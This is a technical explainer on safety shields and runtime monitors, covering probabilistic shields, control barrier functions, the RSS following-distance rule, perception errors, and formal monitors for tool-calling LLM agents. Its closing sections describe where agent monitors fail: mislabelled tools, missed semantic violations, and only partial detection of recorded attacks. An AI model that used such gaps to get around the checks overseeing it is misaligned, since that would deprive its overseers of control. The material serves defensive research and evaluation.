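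The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/p_min. Suppose a surge in the water mains hits the tank once a year, and a sample covers one second. Ruling out an event that rare would take about 116 million samples, or 3.7 years of readings, for a single combination of state and action. If the designer instead sets p_min to 1%, a few hundred samples will probably be enough to "rule out" the surge, and the model will wrongly omit it even though the calculation is correct.

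### How the robust shields performed

The researchers tested their shields in three simulated environments, each in two variants:

| Environment | Rule | Required probability of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download action at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media streaming, alternative | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% |
| Colour bomb gridworld | Never enter a cell with a bomb | 50% |
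| Colour bomb gridworld, timed rule | After entering a bomb cell, reach a medic within ten steps and stay for one more | 99% |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 95% |
| Slippery Pacman | Never meet the ghost, although moves sometimes go wrong | 50% |

The experiments compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used robust MDPs, with either a known graph or a known p_min. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95%.

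With small and moderate samples, the shields built on point estimates often missed the required probability, even when the agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met it wherever they could be built. In slippery Pacman, small samples left the uncertainty sets so wide that no shield could satisfy the rule. With more data, the robust shields became less restrictive, and rewards approached those under the shield built on the true probabilities.

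The evaluation was small, with 15 episodes per measurement and three random seeds. An agent with a 95% probability of following the rule in each episode would still have about a 10% chance of completing all 45 without a violation. The results therefore can't confirm that an agent meets the 99% requirement, and confidence in that figure has to come from the theorem. They are more informative about large failures, such as those of the point-estimate shields. The requirements were also mostly lenient. Four of the six rules permit a violation in half of all runs, which hardly anyone would accept for a drone near people.

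### The assumptions that remain

The samples and test episodes came from simulators of the same environments, so the experiments couldn't show whether the simulators matched reality. The theorem applies to the process that generated the samples, which here was a simulator. If a simulated drone is easier to control than the real one, more samples give a more precise estimate of the simulator's probability, which is still wrong for the real drone.

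Sampling the real system instead would often be impractical. For the abstraction with 2,222 states and two actions, 20,000 samples per state-action pair would require about 89 million trials. Many of them would have to start right next to a bad state, so collecting the data could cause the accidents the shield is meant to prevent. Using logs from past operation avoids deliberately taking this risk, but the logs may contain few samples from the dangerous states.

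The abstraction also has to keep real states separate unless they have the same labels, available actions and sets of transition probabilities. Suppose B fails 1% of the time on calm days and 11% on windy ones, but the model doesn't include the weather. If both kinds of day are equally common, the risk estimated from the samples will be about 6%. This average is within the 10% limit, but the risk of a single use of B on a windy day exceeds it.

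The theorem also assumes that the environment doesn't change, but because the adversary may choose different probabilities at every step, the guarantee still holds under any drift that stays within the sets. More data makes the sets narrower, so they allow less drift. After 60 failures in 1,000 trials, the interval for B still covers a rise to 7% through wear. After 6,000 failures in 100,000 trials, it runs only from 5.9% to 6.1%, and the same wear would invalidate the guarantee. Long-lived systems therefore need either a model monitor to detect such changes or deliberately wider sets.

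### Approximate shields

Many systems have too many states and actions to enumerate. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the budget but does not use a model. A neural network, the critic, learns to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. If the agent's choices would exceed its budget according to these estimates, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

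The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. It bounds the expected cost, with a margin for the critic's error, but doesn't directly bound the probability of a violation. The cost is also discounted, so later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 100 steps from now counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The margin depends on the critic's largest error over all states and actions, which is hard to bound for a neural network because the network may be accurate in every state the agent has visited and badly wrong in the next.

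In the researchers' experiments, ProSh stayed within its cost limits during training. This is encouraging evidence about those tasks, but it doesn't provide the missing bound on the critic's error.

Other approximate shields learn a model of the dynamics and use it to simulate what could happen next. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), by Goodall and Belardinelli, as an example that relies on random simulation. According to the 2026 paper, shields on learned dynamics generally lack finite-sample guarantees, which are bounds that hold at a stated confidence after a given number of samples.

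## Proofs for physical motion under bounded disturbance

A train or a car moves through a continuum of positions and speeds, so engineers usually describe its motion with a differential equation instead of a list of states. A common form is

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u + w, with w in W

Here x is the state, such as position and speed, x′ is its rate of change, and u is the control input. The function f describes how the state changes without control, and g describes how the control acts on it. The disturbance w covers other influences, such as wind and slopes. The set W of values that w may take is the disturbance model. As in the worst-case games over finite models, the proofs must hold for every value in W.

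### Barrier functions and reachable sets

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the example of a train that must stop before a given point on the track. Suppose it travels at 30 m/s, its brakes can slow it by 1 m/s², and slopes and wind can change this by up to 0.1 m/s². In the worst case it slows by 0.9 m/s² and needs 30²/(2 × 0.9) = 500 metres to stop. This suggests the function

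h(x) = e − p − v²/(2 × 0.9)

where p is the train's position, v its speed and e the point it must not pass. The value of h is the distance that would be left over after a worst-case stop, and the safe set consists of all states with h ≥ 0.

A control barrier function is a function h for which the controller always has an input u that satisfies the following condition for every w in W:

h′ ≥ −α(h)

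Here h′ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly while the train has room to spare, more slowly as h approaches zero, and not at all at zero. If h starts at or above zero and the controller always satisfies the condition, h never becomes negative. This proves safety for an unlimited time without computing a trajectory. A shield can enforce the condition by solving a small optimization problem at each step.

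The difficult part is finding a suitable h. The distance to the stopping point, e − p, would be a poor choice because the brakes change the train's speed and affect its position only later, so the train may still be moving when that distance reaches zero.

The other main tool is the worst-case reachable set. For each time t, this set contains every state the system could be in, given its possible starting states, its controller and all disturbances that stay within W. If none of these sets up to time T contains an unsafe state, no violation can occur before T. The braking train, for instance, stops between 409 and 500 metres from where it starts braking. As with an abstraction, overestimating the set keeps the guarantee valid but makes the shield more cautious.

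Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead works backwards from the unsafe states to compute the continuous counterpart of the winning region. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the train's two variables require 10,000 points, and the eleven variables of a simulated hopping robot in their experiments would require 10²².

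### Timing, actuators and the starting state

The basic version of Feng and colleagues' train has no disturbance. At least once every T seconds, the controller decides whether to brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A. It may accelerate only if

p + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The second and third terms are the distance the train covers until the next decision, and the fourth is the braking distance from its new speed. The theorem has the form

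Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

This means that if the initial condition Init is true, the train stays safe however many times the controller (Ctrl) and the physical motion (Plant) alternate.

Suppose the train travels at 30 m/s, with maximum acceleration A = 0.5 m/s², braking B = 1 m/s² and at most T = 1 second between decisions. The controller may then accelerate if at least 495 metres remain before the stopping point. If it accelerates at exactly that distance and its next decision comes after two seconds, the train can overrun the stopping point by 46 metres. Barrier proofs in continuous time have the same weakness if a computer checks the condition only at intervals.

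The proof also depends on how strong the brakes are. If they slow the train at only 0.9 m/s², it can overrun by up to 52 metres even when every decision is on time. The braking limits determine which inputs the controller can choose from in the barrier condition, so a function that is a valid barrier for strong brakes may not be valid for weak ones.

Finally, the train has to start in a state from which it can stop. For this model, Init requires p + v²/(2B) ≤ e. If someone switches on the shield when the train is travelling at 30 m/s with 400 metres left, the shield can't prevent an overrun, because stopping takes 450 metres.

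### When the disturbance exceeds its bound

If w leaves W, the basic barrier theorem no longer applies, and it does not bound how bad the result could be. For the train with the 500-metre limit, a steeper slope that reduces braking by 0.2 m/s² instead of 0.1 increases the stopping distance to 562.5 metres, so the train could overrun the limit by up to 62.5 metres.

Other systems can fail far more abruptly. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, consider the system

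x′ = −x + x²u

with the rule that x must not exceed 2. Without a disturbance, the controller can simply set u = 0, because x then moves towards zero. Now suppose a disturbance d adds to the input. If x starts at 2 and d is constant at 0.5, x stays exactly at 2. At any higher constant value, x grows without limit. With d = 1, the equation has x reaching infinity after about 0.7 time units.

Input-to-state safety is a property that rules out such behaviour for disturbances up to a stated size. The controller has to guarantee

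h(x(t)) + γ(‖d‖∞) ≥ 0

at all times. Here ‖d‖∞ is the largest size the disturbance reaches, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The state may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the disturbance, and without a disturbance the original guarantee returns. In this version, the disturbance acts through the same channel as the control, so w = g(x)d. A side wind on a vehicle whose motors can't push sideways doesn't fit this form.

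Kolathaya and Ames achieve this by adding a term to the controller that pushes the state away from the boundary. The push is stronger where the input has more influence on h. If ε is the strength of this term and α(h) = λh, the bound becomes

h(x(t)) ≥ −‖d‖∞²/(4ελ)

In the example, with ε and λ both equal to 1, x can't exceed 2 + d²/4. For d = 1, this bound is 2.25, whereas the original controller let x grow without limit. The bound can be very loose. For a constant d of 10, it is 27, but x settles near 3.1.

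The bound helps engineers choose a safety margin. Kolathaya and Ames recall earlier experiments with barrier functions in which small sensing errors made vehicles cross the edges of narrow lanes, and delays in sensing and actuation made flying robots collide. Engineers usually responded by adding a buffer, but had no method for calculating its size. With input-to-state safety, they can shrink the permitted region by γ of the largest disturbance they expect, so that even a worst-case excursion stays within the safe region. The 2026 paper *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* applies the same kind of barrier function to humanoid robots.

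This still requires an estimate of the largest disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames state their main definition only for disturbances below a certain size, and *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) includes a similar limit. They argue that a version without a limit would be less useful because a huge disturbance allows the state to go far into the unsafe region. A larger ε reduces the excursion but requires more from the actuators, and the bound fails if they can't provide it.

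### The following-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies worst-case reasoning to road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their aim is that a self-driving car never causes an accident, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. They don't promise that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

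For a car following another in the same lane, the rule requires a gap of at least

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car accelerates at rate a throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

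Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car accelerates by at most 3 m/s². If it can brake at 6 m/s² and the front car brakes at no more than 8, the required gap is 15 + 0.4 + 82.7 − 56.3 = 41.8 metres. Other braking assumptions give very different results:

| Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Required gap (metres) |
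|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 41.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 83.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 53.1 |
| no limit | 6 | 98.1 |

The rear car may drive freely while the gap is large enough. When the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped. The safety proof is by induction. It divides the journey into stretches that each begin in a safe situation and shows that no stretch contains a collision.

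Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. Suppose the cars are 41.8 metres apart and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car drives at the limits of what the rule allows, it hits the stationary front car at about 42 km/h. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² but the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 6, the impact speed is about 65 km/h.

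A broken assumption doesn't always cause a crash, because the other assumptions may leave a safety margin. If the rear car in the first case holds its speed during the response time and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops more than 15 metres short of the front car.

The proof also depends on how other vehicles behave. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the framework, notes that safety is often unachievable unless those vehicles respect the same principles of responsibility. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that RSS also assumes the car detects all road users perfectly, so the model does not cover sensor errors.

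### Checking the formula and its inputs

Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, fixed a small error that an engineer at a car-parts company had noticed in the original derivation of this short formula. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, later proved the rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Algebra mistakes are much less likely in a machine-checked proof. The proof also lists its preconditions: the cars start at a safe distance, neither drives backwards, and b_min is less than b_max.

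The last precondition excludes a problem that Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) identified in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop, so if the rear car has much better brakes, its calculated path can pass through the front car partway and still end behind it. The paper adds a second distance calculation for this case.

Most of their concerns are about the numbers in the formula. Overheating, water or wear can weaken the rear car's brakes, and a curve leaves less tyre grip for braking. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. If a 10% slope reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², the gap in the first row of the table grows from 42 to 50 metres. The front car may also brake harder than expected. Most cars aren't designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but different tyres or upgraded brakes can raise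 the limit, and some tyre materials have a friction coefficient above 1.

Using the worst value for every input would cover all these cases, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want a car that always leaves enough room to stop on an icy hill. They suggest dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own strict bounds and proof. The proof then holds if the car has correctly identified its region, so the uncertainty moves from the braking figures to that identification. This is progress if the car can reliably tell ice from dry asphalt, and it at least shows where the remaining risk is.

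### Who chooses the bounds

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the values, because a higher b_max makes the assumption safer but slows traffic. The engineering organization IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It lists which aspects of other road users' behaviour a safety model has to consider in each of a set of common driving scenarios.

The standard is about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE (2022), in an overview of the near-final draft, defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a car following another, the required assumption is that the front car's braking stays below a maximum, β_max. The overview gives no value for β_max, and one can't be derived from the definition, which sets no threshold for how rare an event must be before designers may ignore it.

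The overview cites two existing regulations as precedents. A German rule allows designers to assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² by the automated system as an emergency manoeuvre. Published values for other road users vary widely. Maximum pedestrian speeds in the studies the overview lists range from 1.8 m/s for walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for running, which is about the top speed of a world-class sprinter.

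IEEE has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, with methods for finding and validating values. According to IEEE's working group page, the 2022 standard excludes perception and prediction errors and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard doesn't prescribe how the automated car itself should behave or guarantee that two conforming cars are safe together. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard and still choose a b_max that is too low.

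Taking the values from ordinary traffic data can lead to this mistake. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, analysed almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. For each scenario, they used the most extreme observed value as the bound. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the front vehicle never braked harder than 2.0 m/s².

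That value is a fair description of calm campus traffic, but it would be dangerous to use as b_max. With the example's other numbers and both cars at 50 km/h, the original formula would give a gap of zero, and the corrected calculation only 1.4 metres. If a child runs into the road and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car needs 15 metres. The rule exists mainly for emergency braking, which is so rare that a few hours of video are unlikely to include it.

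### Tightening the bounds during operation

Feng and colleagues start with cautious bounds and tighten them as the system collects data. In their adaptive version of the train, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The bounds on these constants are parameters in the proof, which holds for any correct values, so tightening them doesn't require a new proof. The shield relies on a braking rate of θ_low·B − φ_high, where θ_low is the current lower bound on θ and φ_high is the current upper bound on φ.

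Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the train initially knows only that θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.1. It can rely on braking at 0.7 m/s², so it has to allow 643 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ at most 0.02, 484 metres are enough.

The statistical assumption is that measurement errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a known standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s², a single measurement of acceleration gives an upper limit 0.31 m/s² above the measured value at 99.9% confidence. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces this margin to 0.03 m/s². A constant sensor bias would violate the assumption, and averaging wouldn't remove the error.

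The example also assumes that θ and φ never change. The shield replaces a bound only if the new one is tighter. If wet leaves later reduce the real braking rate to 0.7 m/s², the shield keeps using the bounds it learned on dry rails, and the train can overrun by 159 metres.

In another of their examples, the slope is unknown and can change along the track, but its effect on acceleration can't vary by more than k per metre, a condition known as Lipschitz continuity. The shield therefore widens the bounds from an old measurement as the train moves away from where it was taken. With k = 0.001, a measurement from 50 metres back needs an extra margin of 0.05 m/s². Someone has to supply k, and a sudden change in slope that exceeds this limit would invalidate the bounds.

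### Gaussian-process shields

Gaussian processes can learn the motion itself, with fewer assumptions about its form. They fit a function to data and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is usually small near the data and larger further away.

In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) combine a Gaussian process with a neural network to predict the next state. They divide the continuous space into regions and build a robust MDP whose probability ranges account for prediction error, noise and region size.

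Reed and Lahijanian's error bound needs a number B that limits how irregular the unknown function can be, measured by its norm in a family of functions that the designer selects. A limited set of samples can't establish B, because the function could jump sharply between two of them. If B is too small, the prediction intervals are too narrow and the guarantee no longer follows. The proof also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Reed and Lahijanian suggest reusing the data that trained the controller, but training logs usually record long runs in which each state depends on the previous one, so this data may not meet that condition.

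The noise in the motion must also have a fixed maximum. Otherwise, as Reed and Lahijanian note, no guarantee can hold for runs of unlimited length. With normally distributed noise, a system that takes ten steps per second and keeps a margin of five standard deviations from the boundary would still cross it about once every four days. The normally distributed errors in Feng and colleagues' train don't cause this problem because they affect only the measurements.

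Goodall and Belardinelli use a Gaussian process to decide when a fallback controller must take over. Before each action, their shield predicts the regions of states the system is likely to reach during the action and the fallback manoeuvre that would follow. It allows the action only if every region is safe and the last lies inside a set where the fallback can keep the system indefinitely. If each check has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the total risk over 1,000 steps is at most 10%.

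The theorem assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated, meaning that its prediction errors stay within a stated multiple of its uncertainty with high probability. It also assumes that the true distribution of future states is close enough to normal that skewness and heavier tails are negligible. Goodall and Belardinelli support the second assumption with tests in which the predictions looked broadly normal. However, small failure probabilities depend on the extreme tails, which are the hardest part to test. If a normal variable exceeds a threshold once in 100,000 cases, a variable with the same mean and variance but a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution exceeds it about 120 times as often.

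In the ten simulated tasks, the shielded agents had no violations at the end of training, but violations did occur early on, while the model was still poorly calibrated. This is a bad time for the assumption to fail, because an untrained agent is also the most likely to take dangerous actions.

The method also needs a fallback controller and its safe set from the start, which requires some knowledge of a system that is assumed to be unknown. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the fallback from the simulator's equations of motion. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so, but the shield intervened at every step, so the fallback was always in control.

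## Proofs that rely on sensors and learned classifiers

The proofs for trains and cars mostly take the vehicle's position, its speed and the obstacles around it as given. In practice, this information comes from gauges, cameras and neural networks, which are all sometimes wrong.

### How a wrong label defeats a correct proof

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, write the labelling function as

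L: S → 2^AP

S is the set of states, and L assigns to each state the statements from a set AP that are true in it. In the survey's example, a robot moves around an office building and must stay out of the conference room while someone is using it:

G(C_busy → ¬C)

C means that the robot is in the conference room, C_busy means that the room is in use, and ¬ means "not".

By definition, L is always right. A real robot has no direct access to the state, so it can't compute L and instead runs a program L̂ on a camera image. Suppose a person is sitting in a corner that the camera doesn't cover. L̂ leaves out C_busy, and the shield lets the robot in. The labels the shield receives satisfy the formula at every step, even though the real events violate it. Similarly, a drone can hit a crane that its camera missed while the label "collision" stays false in the shield's model.

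Some labelling errors are safe. If L̂ reports a person in an empty conference room, the robot waits outside unnecessarily but still follows the rule. For this rule, it is enough that L̂ never misses anyone, which is easier to achieve than always being right. With other rules, errors in either direction are dangerous. The water tank must neither overflow nor run dry, so its gauge must not read too high or too low.

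### Tracking every state that fits the observations

One remedy is to include the limits of the sensors in the model. Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state itself. Their shield keeps a set B of all states the system could be in, given the actions and observations so far. After an action a and an observation z, the new set is

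B′ = {s′ : O(z | s′) > 0, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B}

Here O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′, and P gives the transition probabilities.

The winning region now consists of sets of states. Suppose a robot in the dark cannot tell which of two corridors it is in. In the first, turning left leads to a staircase, and in the second, turning right does. Each corridor has a safe direction, but no direction is safe in both, so the shield has to keep the robot from getting into this position.

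Carr and colleagues build on a theorem that whether a set of states is winning depends only on which states it contains, not on how likely each one is. The designer therefore doesn't need exact probabilities. Even 30 states have more than a billion subsets, but a logic solver can often find a usable part of the winning region without listing them all.

If the rule only forbids certain states, the model has to include every real transition, as for other shields. If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the model's transitions must match the real ones exactly, because otherwise a plan could depend on a transition that doesn't exist. In both cases, the theorems assume that the model's observation function matches the real one.

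In six simulated grid tasks, Carr and colleagues observed no violations by shielded agents. Giving an agent the set B without a shield wasn't enough to keep it safe. In one task, an unshielded agent could have been in any of several cells. It moved south because that move had the highest estimated value (784, against 733 for west), although moving south from some of those cells risked a crash. It then moved south again and hit an obstacle. The observation function was given as part of each task, so these experiments don't show what happens if the designer specifies it incorrectly.

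A camera's observation model is hard to get right. If the model assumes that an obstacle always produces the observation "obstacle", a single missed detection removes the true state from B, and the shield treats the cell ahead as free. If the model instead allows the camera to miss any obstacle at any time, the observation "clear" never rules out an obstacle, and the drone can enter only cells that must be free for some other reason. Even ten clear images in a row don't help, because the method doesn't account for how unlikely ten misses are. Adding probabilities would help if the misses were independent, but a camera that misses a grey cable against a grey sky will probably miss it in the next image too.

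### Allowing for a bounded error

For measurements such as distance and speed, designers can assume a maximum error instead. If the estimate x̂ is never more than ε away from the true state x, the shield can treat every estimate within ε of an unsafe state as unsafe:

Û = {x̂ : |x − x̂| ≤ ε for some x in U}

U is the original unsafe set, and Û is the enlarged one.

The earlier train needs up to 500 metres to stop from 30 m/s if it can rely on braking at 0.9 m/s². Suppose its camera measures the distance to an obstacle to within 20 metres and its speedometer is accurate to within 0.5 m/s. When the speedometer reads 30 m/s, the true speed may be 30.5 m/s, so stopping may take 30.5²/(2 × 0.9) = 517 metres. The obstacle may also be 20 metres closer than measured. The train therefore has to brake when the measured distance falls to 537 metres, so the forbidden region grows by 37 metres. At 60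 m/s, the same errors would add about 53 metres.

This works only if the bound holds for every measurement, including those in fog or at night. It also works only for obstacles that the camera detects. If the camera misses an obstacle, the shield has no measured distance to apply the 20-metre margin to.

### Using sets of labels

A perception module can also report uncertainty about the label itself. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a module that outputs a label such as "pedestrian" should also provide the evidence, an estimate of the uncertainty and the conditions under which the label is reliable, and that it should output "unknown" when those conditions fail. They point to recent work that obtains uncertainty bounds through conformal prediction, a method for calibrating a model's errors on labelled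 examples.

With conformal prediction, the classifier can output a set of labels such as {clear, pedestrian}, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe for every label in the set. The proof holds only if the set contains the true label, and conformal prediction ensures this only with a chosen probability, such as 99% per image.

With 99% coverage per image, about ten prediction sets would miss the true label over a journey of 1,000 images. To keep the probability of any miss on that journey to at most 1%, without assuming that errors are independent, the designer would need 99.999% coverage per image.

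The 99% is also an average over all images. If 2% of images show a pedestrian and the module misses the pedestrian in half of those, its sets can still be right 99% of the time. The guarantee also requires the images on the road to resemble the calibration images, which is an assumption about the environment.

### Rules over tool calls

Similar shields exist for language-model agents, which can call tools, such as functions for sending an email or cancelling a booking. Tool calls are easy to log, so a runtime component can check each call against the log before it runs.

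He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use formulas about the sequence of calls. One of their airline rules allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown any part of it. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

The agent may cancel a reservation only after a check of that reservation has returned "true". Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the log and blocks the call if the resulting log would violate a formula. If every call goes through the monitor, the agent can't make a cancellation that violates the rule, which is a guarantee in the same sense as for other shields.

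However, the guarantee covers only what is in the log. If the airline's database wrongly lists a completed flight as unused, the check returns "true" and the monitor allows the cancellation. He and colleagues therefore assume that each tool has a correct contract, a formal description of the inputs it needs and the results it returns. Soteria stops the run if a result contradicts the contract, whereas the 2017 shield construction permits everything after an impossible reading. But Soteria doesn't stop for a wrong answer in the right format, because such an answer doesn't contradict the contract.

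Other systems enforce similar patterns. *MENTOR* (2026) uses written manuals as the basis for both rules about the order of calls and constraints on their arguments. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) keeps assumptions about the environment separate from the guarantees required of the agent, which makes the assumptions easier to inspect.

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer (the trigger), if the recipient is not a family member (the condition), the agent must ask the user for confirmation (the response). The software reliably carries out the response whenever the condition evaluates to true. But a separate program, which acts as the labelling function, has to determine who is a family member.

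### What is left to judgement

The labelling program can fail on facts that are obvious to people. Wang and colleagues had a language model write safety rules for a household robot, including one against heating unsuitable objects on a stove. The resulting code didn't recognize that a kettle full of wine was unsafe to heat. Another rule, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, even for watering a houseplant.

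Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove more of the enforcement code correct. A language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" into a Python function p, along with preconditions and postconditions. A program verifier then proves

{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the preconditions hold when p starts, the postconditions hold when it finishes.

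At runtime, another call to a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. In an example from the prompt that generates the policy, the text gives one recipient's email address but identifies the other only as "Dona Jhonson". The expected output contains addresses for both, and Dona's has the same domain as the first recipient's. If Dona's real address belongs to another company, the verified function will check the wrong address and may approve an email that the policy forbids.

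Translating a policy into logic can also introduce errors. Miculicich et al. acknowledge that their verification is only as sound as the user's check of the generated conditions. He et al. also had a language model draft their formulas and compared these with the policy clause by clause, but they still found wrong and missing formulas when they later audited their results.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a system designed to handle such errors. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and writes them in temporal logic, and other models and tools determine which statements are true. Because some of the extracted rules may be wrong, the system gives each rule a learned weight instead of enforcing it absolutely. This reduces false alarms, but the system may allow an action that violates a correct rule, so it provides no hard guarantee despite its formal notation.

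Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that the labels are a weaker point than the logic. They replayed recorded runs and checked five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action. On one set of 483 attacks, three monitoring programs, including one with a formal correctness proof, flagged the same 347. But when they kept the rules and changed only how they sorted tools into risk classes, the detection rate ranged from 61.7% to 73.1%.

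Their standard method sorts tools by keywords in their names. In a comparison with hand-assigned labels for 54 tools, about 10% of the labels it assigned were wrong, and it missed 16% of the correct ones (precision 0.90, recall 0.84). In an early version, the keyword "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

Some rules depend on what a text means, such as whether a message is confidential. A log of tool calls records that the agent sent the message, but not whether it was confidential. In a collection of 571 agent records, most of the unsafe cases depended on meaning in this way, including privacy leaks and bad advice. The five rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and they also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. A language model could classify the content and pass a label to the monitor, but the overall guarantee would then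 depend on that model's error rate.

### How to read the reported figures

The table separates what each system guarantees from what its developers measured.

| Work | What holds by proof or construction | Measured result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Tool calls obey the formulas | No violations | 207 airline, retail and computer tasks, with four models |
| Miculicich and colleagues | The policy code meets its written conditions | No successful attacks | Agent Security Bench, with four models |
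| Miculicich and colleagues | As above | 95.1–97.2% accuracy | Access rules for web agents, with three models |
| Wang and colleagues, hand-written rules | The response follows if the condition comes out true | Over 90% of unsafe code runs stopped | 750 risky instructions in 25 categories |
| Wang and colleagues, model-written rules | As above | 87.26% of risky code caught, and violations prevented in 5 of 8 driving scenarios | The code instructions not used as examples, and 8 driving scenarios |
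| Chen and colleagues | No hard guarantee | 90.4% and 91.7% accuracy | Their own benchmark, under two types of attack |
| Kekatos and colleagues | The monitor evaluates the formulas correctly | 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs flagged | 1,931 attacks and 123 harmless runs, all recorded |

Soteria's perfect score confirms that the software works, but a missing formula wouldn't have lowered it, because He and colleagues counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces. Their figures for completed tasks are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. On the computer tasks, Soteria raised the share completed without a violation from the unguarded model's 11.6% to 18.6%, but lowered the share completed overall from 30.2% to 18.6%.

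The attack results for VeriGuard don't show that the proof helped. A simpler guardrail, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack. In a test that added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before formal verification was added. But agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler guardrail, for example 63.3% instead of 40.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

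Wang and colleagues based their hand-written rules on the risk descriptions in the test set, so the 90% measures how well the rules handle risks that their writers had already read about. For the model-written rules, the team used a tenth of the code instructions as examples and tested on the rest. This is a better test of how the rules handle new cases, although those cases came from the same 25 categories as the examples. Some failures occurred because the rules protected only the files named in the examples.

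Chen and colleagues' benchmark has a similar limitation. Each attack was designed to violate at least one policy already extracted from the documents, so the benchmark can't show how many policies the extraction missed. The researchers also tested ShieldAgent on a working web agent, where it gave the agent feedback after each step. Across six websites, 50.7% to 80.5% of the tasks that the agent completed complied with the policies, compared with 22.8% to 67.9% without a guardrail.

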